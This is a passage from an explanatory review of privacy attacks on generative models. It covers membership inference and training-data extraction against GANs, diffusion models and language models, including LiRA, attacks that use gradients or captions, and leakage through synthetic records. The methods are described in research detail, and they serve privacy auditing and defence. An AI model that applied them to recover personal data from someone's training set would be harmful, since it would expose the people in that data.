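# How attacker access, training length, data size and overfitting change the privacy risk of generative models

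## What do these attacks try to learn, and how is their success measured?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or data records resembling its training data. Chatbots and image generators are familiar examples. Some developers also build generative models to make synthetic records, such as artificial patients or bank customers, which they hope to share in place of real ones. Training sets often contain personal information, and training can leave traces of individual examples in the model. Researchers attack models, usually ones trained on public data, to measure how much of this information an outsider could recover.

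Most of this work concerns two attacks. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to decide whether a given example was in a model's training set. Examples in the training set are called members, and all others are called non-members. In an extraction attack, the attacker tries to make the model reproduce a training example, or to recover one from the model.

Testing for membership is older than modern AI. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces it to genomics, where researchers showed that an attacker could tell from a database's published summary statistics whether a particular person's genome was in it. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) calls membership inference a mild breach compared with extraction. The harm depends on what the people in the training set have in common. If a clinic trains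 a model on the records of its HIV patients, an attacker who has someone's ordinary medical record, with no diagnosis in it, can learn the diagnosis by finding out that the record was in the training set. If the training set were a random sample of the population, the same finding would reveal very little.

### How developers train the models

All the attacks exploit some aspect of training. The central quantity is the loss, which is the error that training reduces. It measures something different for each type of model.

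A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has two parts. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator scores real and generated images on how likely each is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to score real images higher and generated ones lower, and adjusts the generator so that its images score higher. These two opposed losses don't measure how well the generator can reproduce a particular training image. The discriminator's score on that image is the nearest substitute, but developers normally discard the discriminator after training, as Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020) note in *GAN-Leaks*. The generator alone gives no score for an image that an attacker wants to test.

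A diffusion model, the design behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion, is a noise remover. For each training image the developer picks a random timestep t, often between 0 and 1,000, and mixes in random noise:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise) as the timestep t rises. The network receives the noisy image and the timestep and estimates the noise. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Its loss is the squared difference between its estimate and the noise the developer added. This loss changes with the timestep and the particular noise, so an image has no single loss value.

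A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Its loss on each token in a passage is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The loss on the passage is the average over its tokens. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of that average, which is low when the loss is low.

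A training step is one update of the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Each step computes the loss on a batch of examples and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With 50,000 images in batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps. The same number of steps can be more epochs on a smaller dataset. Two epochs on half of a dataset take as many steps as one epoch on all of it, but they use each example twice.

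A model overfits when its average loss is lower on its training data than on new data from the same source. The difference between the two averages is called the generalization gap. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) proved that the success of one simple membership attack is proportional to this gap. Others measure overfitting by the ratio of the two losses or by the difference in accuracy, and the choice of measure can greatly change how overfitted a model appears. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) trained an image classifier, which labels pictures rather than generating them, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures. Its accuracy was only about 6 percentage points lower on new images than on training images (93.63% against 99.94%), but its average loss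 was 71 times as high.

All of these measures are averages, so they can hide a few examples that the model fits far better than it would have without training on them. Researchers call it memorization when a model stores information specific to one example, beyond the general pattern of the data.

### The membership game

Yeom and colleagues defined membership inference as a game, and later papers have kept its outline. A challenger draws a training set from a data source, trains a model on it and flips a coin. If the coin lands heads, the challenger picks a random example from the training set; if it lands tails, the challenger draws a fresh example from the same source. The attacker receives the example and some form of access to the model, then guesses how the coin landed.

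Anyone can win half of the rounds by guessing blindly, so only the excess over one half counts as leakage. Members and non-members must come from the same source. If every member were a photograph from 2019 and every non-member one from 2024, an attacker could win by looking at the photographs without using the model. In Yeom and colleagues' version, the example alone carries no information about the coin, but the fresh draw can happen to be an example that is also in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) excludes that case and also lets the attacker draw further data from the source. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026) describes a recent contest on synthetic tables that used nearly the same design. Entrants received a list of records for each model, exactly half of them members.

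In extraction, the attacker has to produce the candidate example instead of being given it, as in the game. Nasr and colleagues count an image as extractable if an efficient procedure that does not receive the image as input can output something within a set distance of it. For Stable Diffusion they set the limit at 0.15, on a pixel-by-pixel scale from 0 to 1. For text, researchers have usually required a word-for-word match. The image rule is strict enough to exclude a perfectly recognisable picture of Barack Obama that Stable Diffusion produced, because it was not a near copy of any one training photograph. The researchers acknowledge that such a picture could still harm someone's privacy. They also describe an attack of intermediate strength, reconstruction, in which the attacker has part of an image and tries to recover the rest.

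Extraction often relies on membership inference. An attacker generates many images and then needs a test to separate copies of training images from novel ones. A test that raises many false alarms is useless for this, even if it performs well on average, which is one reason researchers came to care so much about false alarms.

### Two basic attacks

In the loss threshold attack, from Yeom and colleagues, the attacker computes the candidate's loss under the target model and answers "member" if the loss is below a chosen threshold. Training lowers the loss on members, so they should tend to have lower losses than non-members.

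With a diffusion model, the attacker must first choose a timestep. Matsumoto, Miura and Yanai (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, tried timesteps across the whole range of 1,000 and got the best results at 350 under one noise schedule and at 200 under another. The value of a was about 0.7 in both cases, so the best timestep seems to depend on the amount of noise rather than the step number. Nasr and colleagues, using a stronger attack, found the best range to be 50 to 300. They conjecture that members stand out only at intermediate noise levels, because the task is easy for any image when there is very little noise and too hard when there is a lot.

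A single loss threshold can misclassify examples because some are easier to predict than others. A language model will give a stock legal phrase a low loss whether or not the document containing it was in the training set, so the threshold flags the phrase either way. An unusual name and address may keep a fairly high loss even after the model has trained on them, so the threshold can miss them.

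Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) corrects for this by estimating what the loss on an example would be with and without training on that example.

1. The attacker trains many reference models, also called shadow models, on random subsets of data from the same source as the target's. About half of them have the candidate in their training set.
2. The attacker computes the candidate's loss under every reference model. This gives one group of losses from models that trained on the candidate (IN) and one from models that did not (OUT).
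3. The attacker fits a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to each group. This takes only a mean and a variance for each.
4. The attacker computes the candidate's loss under the target model.
5. The attacker divides the height of the IN curve at that loss by the height of the OUT curve. The larger the ratio, the stronger the evidence of membership.

In an invented example, an address has an average loss of 2.0 under the IN models and 2.3 under the OUT models, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. The target model gives it a loss of 2.05, where the IN curve is about 20 times as high as the OUT curve, which is good evidence of membership. The legal phrase averages 0.90 under the IN models and 0.91 under the OUT models, and the target model gives it 0.90. The ratio is almost exactly 1, so the attacker learns almost nothing. A loss threshold of 1.5 would have missed the address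 and flagged the phrase without good evidence.

Attacks use the loss differently depending on the type of model. For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues found that raw losses do not follow a bell curve, so they first convert the model's confidence p in the right answer to log(p/(1 − p)), which roughly does. For diffusion models, Nasr and colleagues use the diffusion loss, but average it over several draws of noise and over mirrored copies of the image to make the measurement less noisy. On CIFAR-10, averaging raised the share of members they detected from 7% to 44% when they allowed only 0.1% of non-members to be wrongly flagged as members. For language models, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss on a passage of text.

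LiRA's main drawback is that it requires training many reference models. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for most of their tests, though the same set can be used for every candidate if each candidate appears in half of the training sets. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models. They settled on 128 reference models per attack because doubling that number improved the result by only 0.2%. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes this much training as prohibitive for large modern models and mentions newer attacks that need fewer reference models.

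LiRA also has an offline version that needs less computation. It uses only OUT models, which the attacker can train before knowing whom to test, and measures how surprising the target model's loss on a candidate would be if the candidate were a non-member. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, it detected at most a fifth fewer members than the full version at a 0.1% false alarm rate. It did much worse in tests by Jebreel and Sánchez, who attacked classifiers trained with standard measures against overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the offline version was no better than guessing on average, while the full version still worked to some degree.

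### What the attacker can see

Both attacks need the loss, and whether an attacker can get it depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. An image generator outputs images, while a language model may output text alone or text with token probabilities, from which the attacker can compute the loss directly. Two black-box attacks can therefore start from very different information. With gray-box access, the attacker also sees some internal results, such as the partly denoised images of a diffusion model, but not the weights. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute both the loss on any example and its gradient (how the loss changes as each weight changes). *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing* (2026), a paper on protecting diffusion models, uses the same three categories.

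Many papers use the terms "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" differently. The US standards institute NIST (2025) reserves "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. An attacker who has the model and its weights but not its training data is gray-box. Wu and Cao also include the training set in white-box access, but they use "gray-box" for an attacker who has part of the training data. They object that some studies that claim a black-box setting are gray-box by this definition.

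Chen and colleagues define four levels of attacker access to GANs. At the first, the attacker sees only generated images. At the second, which they call partial black-box access, the attacker also knows the random input behind each image. The third adds the generator's weights, and the fourth adds the discriminator. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) uses "partial black-box" differently, for an attacker who has generated data and a separate reference dataset. In the MIDST contest, black-box entrants received everything that white-box entrants did except the models themselves.

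The same attack can require different access on different models, so it is safer to check what the attacker had than to rely on the label "black-box" or "white-box". Jebreel and Sánchez correctly call LiRA a black-box attack, because a classifier returns its confidence with every answer. Nasr and colleagues needed white-box access to run LiRA on a diffusion model, because an image generator returns a picture but no loss.

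### Scoring an attack

Most attacks give each example a score, and the attacker labels those above a chosen threshold as "members" of the training set. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual members above the threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Suppose two hypothetical attacks each rank the same 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members by how likely each example is to be a member. The "broad" attack puts 600 members and 400 non-members in a likely group and the rest in an unlikely group, then ranks the examples at random within each group. The "narrow" attack identifies 50 members with certainty and ranks the other 1,950 examples at random below them.

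If the attacker accuses everyone in the broad attack's likely pile, it classifies 600 members and 600 non-members correctly, so its accuracy is 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%. The TPR is 60% and the FPR is 40%. Yeom and colleagues call the TPR minus the FPR the attacker's advantage, which is 0.20 here. An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. (Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one example can change the distribution of trained models, caps the advantage.) If the attacker tolerates an FPR of only 1%, or 10 false accusations, it can accuse only a fortieth of the likely pile, which is 25 examples, 15 of them members. The TPR at 1% FPR is therefore 1.5%, and 40% of the accusations are still false.

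For the narrow attack, the best threshold lies just below the 50 certain cases. The attack then classifies those 50 and all 1,000 non-members correctly, for an accuracy of 52.5% and an advantage of 0.05. Lowering the threshold to reach a 1% FPR flags 10 non-members and, by chance, roughly 10 more members. This brings the total to about 60 members, a TPR of 6%.

Papers often summarise an attack across all thresholds with the AUC, the probability that it scores a random member above a random non-member. In the narrow attack, 5% of members score above every non-member, and the other 95% score above a random non-member half the time, so the AUC is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525.

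| Measure | Broad attack | Narrow attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 52.5% |
| Advantage | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.525 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 1.5% | about 6% |
| Members found before the first false accusation | 1 or 2, by luck | at least 50 |

The broad attack is clearly better by accuracy, advantage and AUC, but it cannot identify anyone with confidence, whereas the narrow attack exposes 50 people.

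Real attacks can behave like the broad one. Carlini and colleagues ran the loss threshold attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier and got an accuracy of 60%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the attack rates most likely to be members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest losses, every image was a non-member. The attack could reliably identify some non-members but not members, and at an FPR of 0.1% it detected no members. Carlini and colleagues therefore urge researchers to report the TPR at a very low FPR, and many papers on generative models now do, often at an FPR of 1%.

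The top of a ranking can also be more informative than the AUC suggests. Hayes and colleagues never reached an AUC of 0.7 against language models trained in the usual way, for one epoch on a dataset matched to the model's size. Yet of the 1,000 passages that LiRA ranked highest for one such model, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected by chance. This is real leakage, but the 287 mistakes leave it well short of the certainty in the invented example.

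The example's equal groups make the attack look more precise than it would be if members were rare. At 1% FPR, the narrow attack makes about 70 accusations, of which 60 are right, a precision of 86%. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, there are 99,000 non-members for the same 1,000 members. The same FPR then produces 990 false accusations alongside the 60 correct ones, and precision falls to about 6%. Carlini and colleagues preferred TPR and FPR because neither depends on how common members are, which is often unknown. Those rates make sense for comparing attacks, but a person facing an accusation will care about precision.

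A stricter threshold would help if the attacker could set it accurately. In practice, the attacker doesn't know which examples the target was trained on and has to set the threshold using the reference models. Jebreel and Sánchez tested this on CIFAR-10 classifiers with standard protection against overfitting. They aimed for an FPR of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average. LiRA's precision was 91% when 10% of the candidates were members and 67% when 1% were, with wide variation between target models. At such strict thresholds, the examples LiRA flagged also changed considerably from one training run to the next, although their ranking by likelihood ratio was steadier. They did not test generative models, where the figures may differ.

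## How much more does an attacker learn from the weights than from the outputs?

Researchers have compared the two kinds of access since *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017), which presented the first membership attacks on generative models. Hayes and colleagues trained each GAN on a random tenth of a public image collection, either CIFAR-10 or Labeled Faces in the Wild, which holds 13,233 photographs of faces from the web. The attacker received the whole collection and the size of the training set, and had to pick that many images as the ones used in training. Random guessing would get 10% right.

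The white-box attacker scored every image with the GAN's discriminator and picked the top tenth as training-set members. Once the GAN had trained for a few hundred epochs, every pick was correct on both the faces and CIFAR-10. The black-box attacker had only generated images, so this attacker trained a second GAN on them and used its discriminator instead. With this method, 40% of picks were correct on the faces and 37% on CIFAR-10, about four times the rate for guessing. An attacker who also knew 30% of the members and 30% of the non-members reached 60% on the faces and 58% on CIFAR-10.

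A third test used retina photographs of people with diabetic eye disease, for which guessing would be 20% accurate. An attacker using the discriminator reached 95% accuracy. A black-box attacker with only generated images reached 22%, barely better than guessing, but partial knowledge of the members and non-members raised this to 81%.

Access to the inside of the model does not guarantee success. Hayes, Melis and colleagues also attacked BEGAN, a GAN design that overfitted less. On CIFAR-10, only 19% of the picks made using its discriminator were correct. Their white-box results also depend on the discriminator, which developers normally throw away, so they don't show how much an attacker could learn from a generator's weights.

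### From samples to the full model

Chen and colleagues filled that gap by testing each of their four levels of access on GANs trained on 20,000 portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. At the first three levels the attacker looks for the generated image closest to the candidate and treats a close match as evidence of membership. Each level makes the search more effective:

- With generated images only, the attacker searches through 20,000 of them.
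- With the random inputs too, the attacker can keep adjusting an input so that the output looks more like the candidate.
- With the generator's weights, the attacker can calculate which adjustment will help most, instead of finding it by trial and error.

Simple portraits are easy for any generator to match, whether or not it trained on them. The attacker therefore subtracts the distance between the candidate and the closest match that a reference GAN produces. At the fourth level, the attacker uses the discriminator's scores, as in *LOGAN*.

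The table gives the AUC for two of the targets, PGGAN and VAEGAN. PGGAN produced more realistic images than the other GANs in the study. VAEGAN is a hybrid that is also trained to reproduce its training images.

| What the attacker has | PGGAN | VAEGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Generated images and their random inputs | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| The generator's weights | 0.68 | 0.76 |
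| The discriminator as well | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The drop in VAEGAN's last figure, from 0.76 to 0.61, comes from switching to a different attack that worked less well on this model. Extra access can't hurt an attacker, who is free to ignore it. The figure for any level of access is only the score of the best attack tried at that level.

The gain from the weights also has more than one cause. Before the correction with a reference GAN, the AUC on PGGAN was 0.57 with the random inputs and only slightly higher, 0.59, with the weights. The correction added 0.01 to the AUC with the random inputs and 0.09 to the AUC with the weights. The white-box attacker could train a reference GAN of the same design as the target, while the black-box attackers used one generic reference GAN trained on a different set of faces. On this model, knowing how to build a good reference seems to have mattered more than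 the better search that the weights allow.

### Access and the amount of data

How much more an attacker learns from the weights also depends on how much the outputs already reveal. Matsumoto and colleagues trained diffusion models on 12,000, 6,000 and 600 images and tested a white-box and a black-box attack on each. The white-box attack applied a threshold to the loss at timestep 350. The black-box attack compared the candidate with 12,000 generated images, as in Chen and colleagues' first level. Each cell below lists the white-box result first.

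| Training images | CIFAR-10, AUC | CIFAR-10, TPR at 1% FPR | CelebA, AUC | CelebA, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0.552 / 0.503 | 1.5% / 1.2% | 0.635 / 0.503 | 2.9% / 1.1% |
| 6,000 | 0.801 / 0.499 | 5.7% / 0.9% | 0.973 / 0.497 | 65.3% / 0.9% |
| 600 | 1.000 / 0.931 | 100% / 77.5% | 1.000 / 0.762 | 100% / 47.3% |

For these diffusion models, access to the weights gave the largest advantage in AUC with 6,000 training images. At that size, an attacker with the weights could identify about two thirds of the CelebA members at a 1% FPR, while an attacker with only the generated images did no better than chance. Both attackers did well with 600 images, and neither learned much with 12,000.

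The pattern is less consistent by other measures. On CIFAR-10, the gap in TPR at 1% FPR was widest at 600 images. AUC cannot exceed 1, so the gap in AUC has to shrink once the black-box attack works well. The researchers kept the total amount of training roughly constant, so models trained on 600 images saw each image about 10,000 times, while those trained on 12,000 saw each about 500 times. The rows therefore mix the effect of having less data with the effect of repeating it more often.

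The black-box figures also depend on how many denoising steps the model uses to generate its images. Those in the table are for 20 steps. For the model trained on 600 CelebA images, Matsumoto and colleagues found an AUC of 0.539 with 10 steps, 0.762 with 20 and 0.966 with 50. From 10 to 50 steps, the images also became much more realistic, with the FID (a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better) falling from 101 to 12. An attacker who can request higher-quality images may need the weights much less.

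With GANs, the advantage of inside access was greatest or close to greatest on the smallest dataset, not on a mid-sized one. For a GAN trained on 600 CIFAR-10 images, an attacker with the discriminator reached an AUC of 1.000, while an attacker with only the generated images reached 0.526. On CelebA the figures were 0.940 and 0.524. The GANs' images were very poor at this size, with an FID of about 190 or more, which may be why they revealed so little.

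### What intermediate images reveal

The partly denoised images available to a gray-box attacker can be nearly as useful as the loss. Some methods of generation, including the one Matsumoto and colleagues used (DDIM), can run without adding fresh noise between steps. Each image then follows exactly from the previous one and the network's estimate of the noise in it:

next image = √(b/a) × current image + [√(1 − b) − √(b(1 − a)/a)] × estimated noise

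Here a and b are the values of the noise schedule at the current and next steps, as in the formula for noisy images in the previous section. An attacker who knows the schedule and sees both images can solve this equation for the estimated noise. If the attacker made the current image by mixing known noise into the candidate, they can compute the loss by comparing that noise with the estimate. The attacker doesn't need the weights, but must be able to feed their own noisy image into the process.

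Pang and Wang (2025), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*, describe several attacks that use intermediate images. Duan and colleagues and Kong and colleagues used estimation errors at different timesteps. Hu and colleagues used the intermediate images to estimate how probable the candidate is under the model. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* that the first two attacks depend on the absence of fresh noise. These two attacks therefore do not carry over directly to generation methods that add fresh noise, which would be a second unknown in the equation above.

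It is unclear how often an attacker would have this kind of access. Pang and Wang argue that someone who trained a model on private images without permission would try to hide the details and show only finished pictures.

### What gradients add to the loss

The gradient contains far more numbers than the loss. The loss measures only how large the model's error is on an image, while the gradient also depends on how the model's estimate for that image would change if each weight changed. Pang and colleagues argue that earlier white-box attacks on diffusion models wasted this information.

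Two examples can have the same loss but different gradients. Suppose a model with two weights multiplies each weight by one input and adds the results to get its estimate. If the estimate is too high by 0.5 on two examples, the loss, measured as squared error, is 0.25 on both. The gradient is twice the error multiplied by the inputs, so it is (1, 0) for an example with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 3) for one with inputs (0, 3).

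That alone doesn't mean the difference is related to membership. The researchers reason that training has already adjusted the weights to fit the members, so members should need less further adjustment and have smaller gradients. Experiments are needed to show whether this signal is strong enough to be useful.

The diffusion model for CIFAR-10 has about 114 million weights, too many for an attack to use each gradient value separately. The attacker averages the candidate's loss over 10 evenly spaced timesteps, computes the gradient of the average, and keeps only one number for each layer of the network, the gradient's overall size in that layer. The attacker then trains a classifier to recognise members from these numbers, using shadow models whose members and non-members are known.

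In the published version, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this attack with an otherwise identical one that used losses at the same timesteps. They also ran LiRA with the same number of shadow models. All the target models trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images for 400 epochs.

| Attack | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 0.71 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Classifier using losses | 0.909 | 13.8% | 0.9% |
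| Classifier using gradients | 0.999 | 99.7% | 82.9% |

This is a large improvement, especially at low false positive rates. So although Matsumoto and colleagues' loss threshold found only 1.5% of members among 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, that may be due as much to the attack as to the model. The experiments differ in other ways, so we can't tell from the two figures how much 4,000 extra images would help.

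There are several reasons to doubt that 99.7% is typical for an attacker who has the weights. The model trained on every image 400 times. In a preliminary test on 5,000 images, Pang and colleagues detected 64% of members at a 1% false-positive rate with the same timestep spacing. The attack also relies on shadow models that fit their data about as closely as the target model fits its own. The attack's accuracy fell to roughly 70% or lower when the shadow and target models had trained to different extents. An attacker who doesn't know how long a downloaded model trained may face this problem.

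The researchers also report success rates close to 100% against a version of Imagen, a text-to-image model, that they trained on 30,000 captioned photographs. They trained it for 600,000 steps in batches of 64, or 1,280 passes through the data. This dataset is much larger than the CIFAR-10 one, but each image was repeated even more times during training.

Evidence from classifiers suggests that the size of the gradient alone is much less useful. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) tested several ingredients of a white-box attack separately on a small classifier of shopping records. One ingredient, the size of the candidate's gradient adjusted for the curvature of the loss, raised the AUC to 0.591 but detected only 1.04% of members at a 1% FPR, about what guessing would achieve.

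The two results are compatible. Pang and colleagues gave their classifier the gradient size for every layer and let it learn from shadow models which combinations indicate membership. They also attacked a different kind of model, with much more repetition in its training. Their experiment shows that these measurements together identify membership better than a few losses do, but it doesn't show that a large or small gradient is good evidence by itself.

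### Does an ideal attacker need the weights?

In 2019 Sablayrolles and colleagues gave a mathematical argument that an ideal attacker needs only the loss. Suri and colleagues dispute one of its premises.

The argument starts from Bayes' rule. The probability that a candidate was in the training set depends on the share of candidates that are members and on how many times more probable the target's weights would be if the candidate had been in the training set than if it had not. To calculate this ratio, the attacker needs to know how training determines the weights.

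Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that the probability of ending up with a given set of weights depends only on the total loss on the training data:

probability of weights ∝ exp(−total training loss / T)

T measures how random the training is. Training almost always produces weights with a very low total loss when T is low, but often produces weights with a higher loss when T is high.

The total is a sum over the members, so adding the candidate to the training set adds one term. Everything to do with the other members cancels out of the ratio, leaving

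exp(−candidate's loss under the target / T) ÷ average of exp(−candidate's loss / T) over models trained without it

The attacker needs the target model's loss to compute the numerator, but can estimate the denominator with reference models because it doesn't depend on the target. On this premise, an attacker who has the loss learns nothing more from the weights. Chen and colleagues used the same reasoning to justify their correction with a reference GAN, but with the distance to the closest generated image instead of the loss.

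Suri and colleagues object that normal training doesn't choose weights in this way. The formula describes a procedure that adds carefully chosen random noise to each update and gradually shrinks the updates. In stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches, the updates don't shrink to zero, and training stops after a finite number of them. The batches also create noise, and the amount varies with the direction in which the weights move.

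Their alternative rests on four main assumptions:

1. Near the end of training, the loss is shaped like a smooth bowl around its lowest point.
2. Training has gone on long enough for the weights to settle into a stable pattern of random movement around that point.
3. The loss at the lowest point is above zero, and the losses on individual records are close to the average.
4. Removing one record changes neither the shape of the bowl nor the loss at its lowest point.

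Under these assumptions, the ideal score contains the candidate's loss and four more terms, two of which matter. One measures how far the candidate would move the weights if training gave it more importance, and the other measures whether it would move them in the same direction as the rest of the data. Computing either one requires gradients and the curvature of the loss, so the attacker needs the weights. Computing the exact score also requires knowing the learning rate and other training settings.

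This is a good argument that loss alone is not always enough, but its assumptions limit where it applies. The researchers expect the fourth assumption to hold when the dataset is large enough and the record is not a rare outlier, but outliers are often the easiest records for attackers to identify. The second assumption fits a large language model trained for a single epoch less well than a small classifier trained until it stops improving.

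Suri and colleagues turned their formula into an attack and tested it on small classifiers. On a dataset of 80,000 shopping records, it had an AUC of 0.703 and a TPR of 13.7% at 1% FPR, compared with 0.644 and 4.7% for LiRA with 127 reference models. The new attack was slightly better than LiRA on pictures of clothes and slightly worse on handwritten digits. An earlier white-box attack based on a related measure of influence did no better than a simple loss threshold on any of the three datasets.

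However, the new attack assumes that the attacker knows every other record in the training set. To test whether this knowledge explained its success, the researchers gave the same knowledge to attacks that used only the loss. On a smaller version of the shopping data, the best of these reached an AUC of 0.737, against 0.791 for the white-box attack. The researchers conclude that most of the white-box attack's advantage came from the weights. The comparison isn't decisive, because these loss-based attacks used only reference models trained without the candidate. Ordinary LiRA, which also uses models trained with the candidate, reached 0.767 without knowing the other records.

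The white-box attack became much weaker when the researchers removed the attacker's knowledge of the other records. They therefore present it as a tool for auditors, such as a developer checking its own model, rather than as a better attack for outsiders. An auditor already has the data and, by using this attack, avoids training reference models.

The 2019 argument has a more basic limit when applied to generative models. In this debate, "black-box" means that the attacker can obtain the loss, which is normal with classifiers but not with image generators. Chen and colleagues noted in 2020 that the best black-box attacks on classifiers did almost as well as white-box ones, and access to the loss helps explain why. Even if Sablayrolles and colleagues were entirely right, an attacker with only generated pictures could still lack most of the useful information.

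### Using captions to attack fine-tuned image models

With a text-to-image model, a black-box attacker can request a particular picture by entering the candidate image's caption. The models in the earlier experiments did not allow this, so the attacker had to generate thousands of images and hope that one resembled the candidate.

Pang and Wang used this to attack Stable Diffusion after fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small new dataset. They targeted only the new data, not the much larger dataset on which the model was originally trained. In the main experiments, they fine-tuned the model on 100 captioned images for 500 epochs.

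The attacker enters the caption several times and measures how similar the resulting pictures are to the candidate. A separate image-recognition network compares them, so the similarity scores reflect the content of the pictures more than their exact pixels. The attacker repeats this with a shadow model and trains a classifier on the scores of that model's members and non-members.

On portraits from CelebA, this gave an AUC of 0.93 or 0.94 and a TPR of 53% to 60% at 1% FPR. Two older black-box attacks, including the one Matsumoto and colleagues used, did no better than guessing when the number of generated images was limited. The TPR figures are rough because the test used 100 members and 100 non-members, so a 1% FPR means one false positive. The results still show that an attacker can get strong evidence of membership without access to the model's internals.

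The attacker needs some help from elsewhere, though:

- **A caption.** If the attacker had only the image, a captioning model could write one. This worked as well as the real caption when the attacker had first adapted the captioning model to similar data. Without that step, the AUC on the portraits fell from 0.93 to about 0.6.
- **Similar images for the shadow model.** They did not have to include any of the target's training images. On the portraits, the attack worked about equally well with and without such an overlap.
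- **A suitable shadow model.** It did not have to share the target's design. Using Kandinsky, a different image generator, lowered the AUC on the portraits from 0.93 to between 0.85 and 0.87.

The attack became less effective on larger fine-tuning sets. With 1,000 images, an attacker who had the real captions was right a little over 60% of the time.

Pang and Wang also tried the method on seven fine-tuned image generators from Civitai, a website where people share such models. Each model imitated an artist or style, and the attack's AUC was between 0.86 and 0.91. But the "members" were works in the relevant style, while the "non-members" were unrelated to the fine-tuning data. The attack could therefore have succeeded by detecting that a model was good at a style, rather than that it had trained on a particular picture. An artist might still find that useful, but these results are weaker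 evidence than the main experiments.

### When the attacker has only synthetic data

Sometimes an attacker can't query the model. For example, a hospital might publish a set of artificial patient records but keep the model that generated them private. Chen and colleagues tested this case with intensive care patients' records, each with 1,071 yes-or-no entries. One of the models they attacked was MEDGAN, a GAN designed for medical records.

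Keeping MEDGAN private made attacks considerably less successful, except when the dataset was tiny. When it trained on 64 patients, an attacker with only the synthetic records reached an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.96 using the generator's weights and 1.00 using the discriminator. With 1,024 patients, the figures were 0.55, 0.65 and 0.85, in the same order. With 8,192, they were 0.51, 0.55 and 0.73.

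Access to the weights made much less difference for another GAN trained on the same kind of records. With 2,048 patients, the attack had an AUC of 0.84 using this model's synthetic records and 0.85 using its generator's weights. Withholding the generator may therefore not protect patients, because the synthetic records may already contain nearly everything this kind of attack can use.

The problem is especially stark for language models because many attackers see only the generated text, which is a very poor substitute for token probabilities.

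The invented address from the previous section has an average loss of 2.0 per token if the model trained on it and 2.3 if it did not. If the address is 20 tokens long, the model's probability of writing it in full is e^−40 with training and e^−46 without. Training has made the address about 400 times as likely. An attacker who can look up token probabilities can see this immediately. But the higher probability is still about 4 in a billion billion, so an attacker who only reads samples will almost certainly never see the address, even in a billion of them. This second attacker has to look for indirect traces, such as related words or phrases that have become slightly more common.

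*The Canary's Echo* (2025) examines what synthetic text reveals about the real data used to train the language model that wrote it. The researchers inserted canaries, passages written for the test, into the training data and varied how often each appeared. They tried to detect the canaries from the model itself and from its synthetic text. They conclude that synthetic text can leak significant information about the real data.

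They also found that the two kinds of attack are good at detecting different passages. An attacker with access to the model can detect a canary more easily the higher its perplexity (how surprising it is), because training changes the model's probabilities for a strange sequence of words in a way the attacker can measure directly. An attacker who sees only synthetic text finds high-perplexity canaries harder to detect than low-perplexity ones, because they have less influence on what the model writes.

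Auditors of language models usually use canaries made of unusual text, because these give the most sensitive test when the auditor has the model. An auditor who finds no trace of these canaries in a synthetic dataset still can't conclude that it is safe to publish, because more ordinary passages may have influenced the synthetic text more. *The Canary's Echo* therefore recommends canaries designed for synthetic text, but even these give only a lower bound on the risk, since a better attack might find more.

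## Does a model leak more the longer it is trained?

"Longer" training can mean more update steps, more passes through the same data, or more time since the model last processed a particular example. These often change together. Suppose a developer trains a language model on a million documents for one epoch and then continues. A second epoch on the same documents adds steps and gives each document another pass, which usually makes the documents easier to detect as training data. Training on a million new documents instead adds about as many steps, but the old documents get no further passes and the model has more time to forget them, which can make them harder to detect.

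### Hundreds and thousands of epochs

Developers often train diffusion models on a small image collection for hundreds or thousands of passes. In 2023, the team that extracted training images from Stable Diffusion also measured how these repeated passes affect membership inference. They trained diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and ran LiRA at different points in training.

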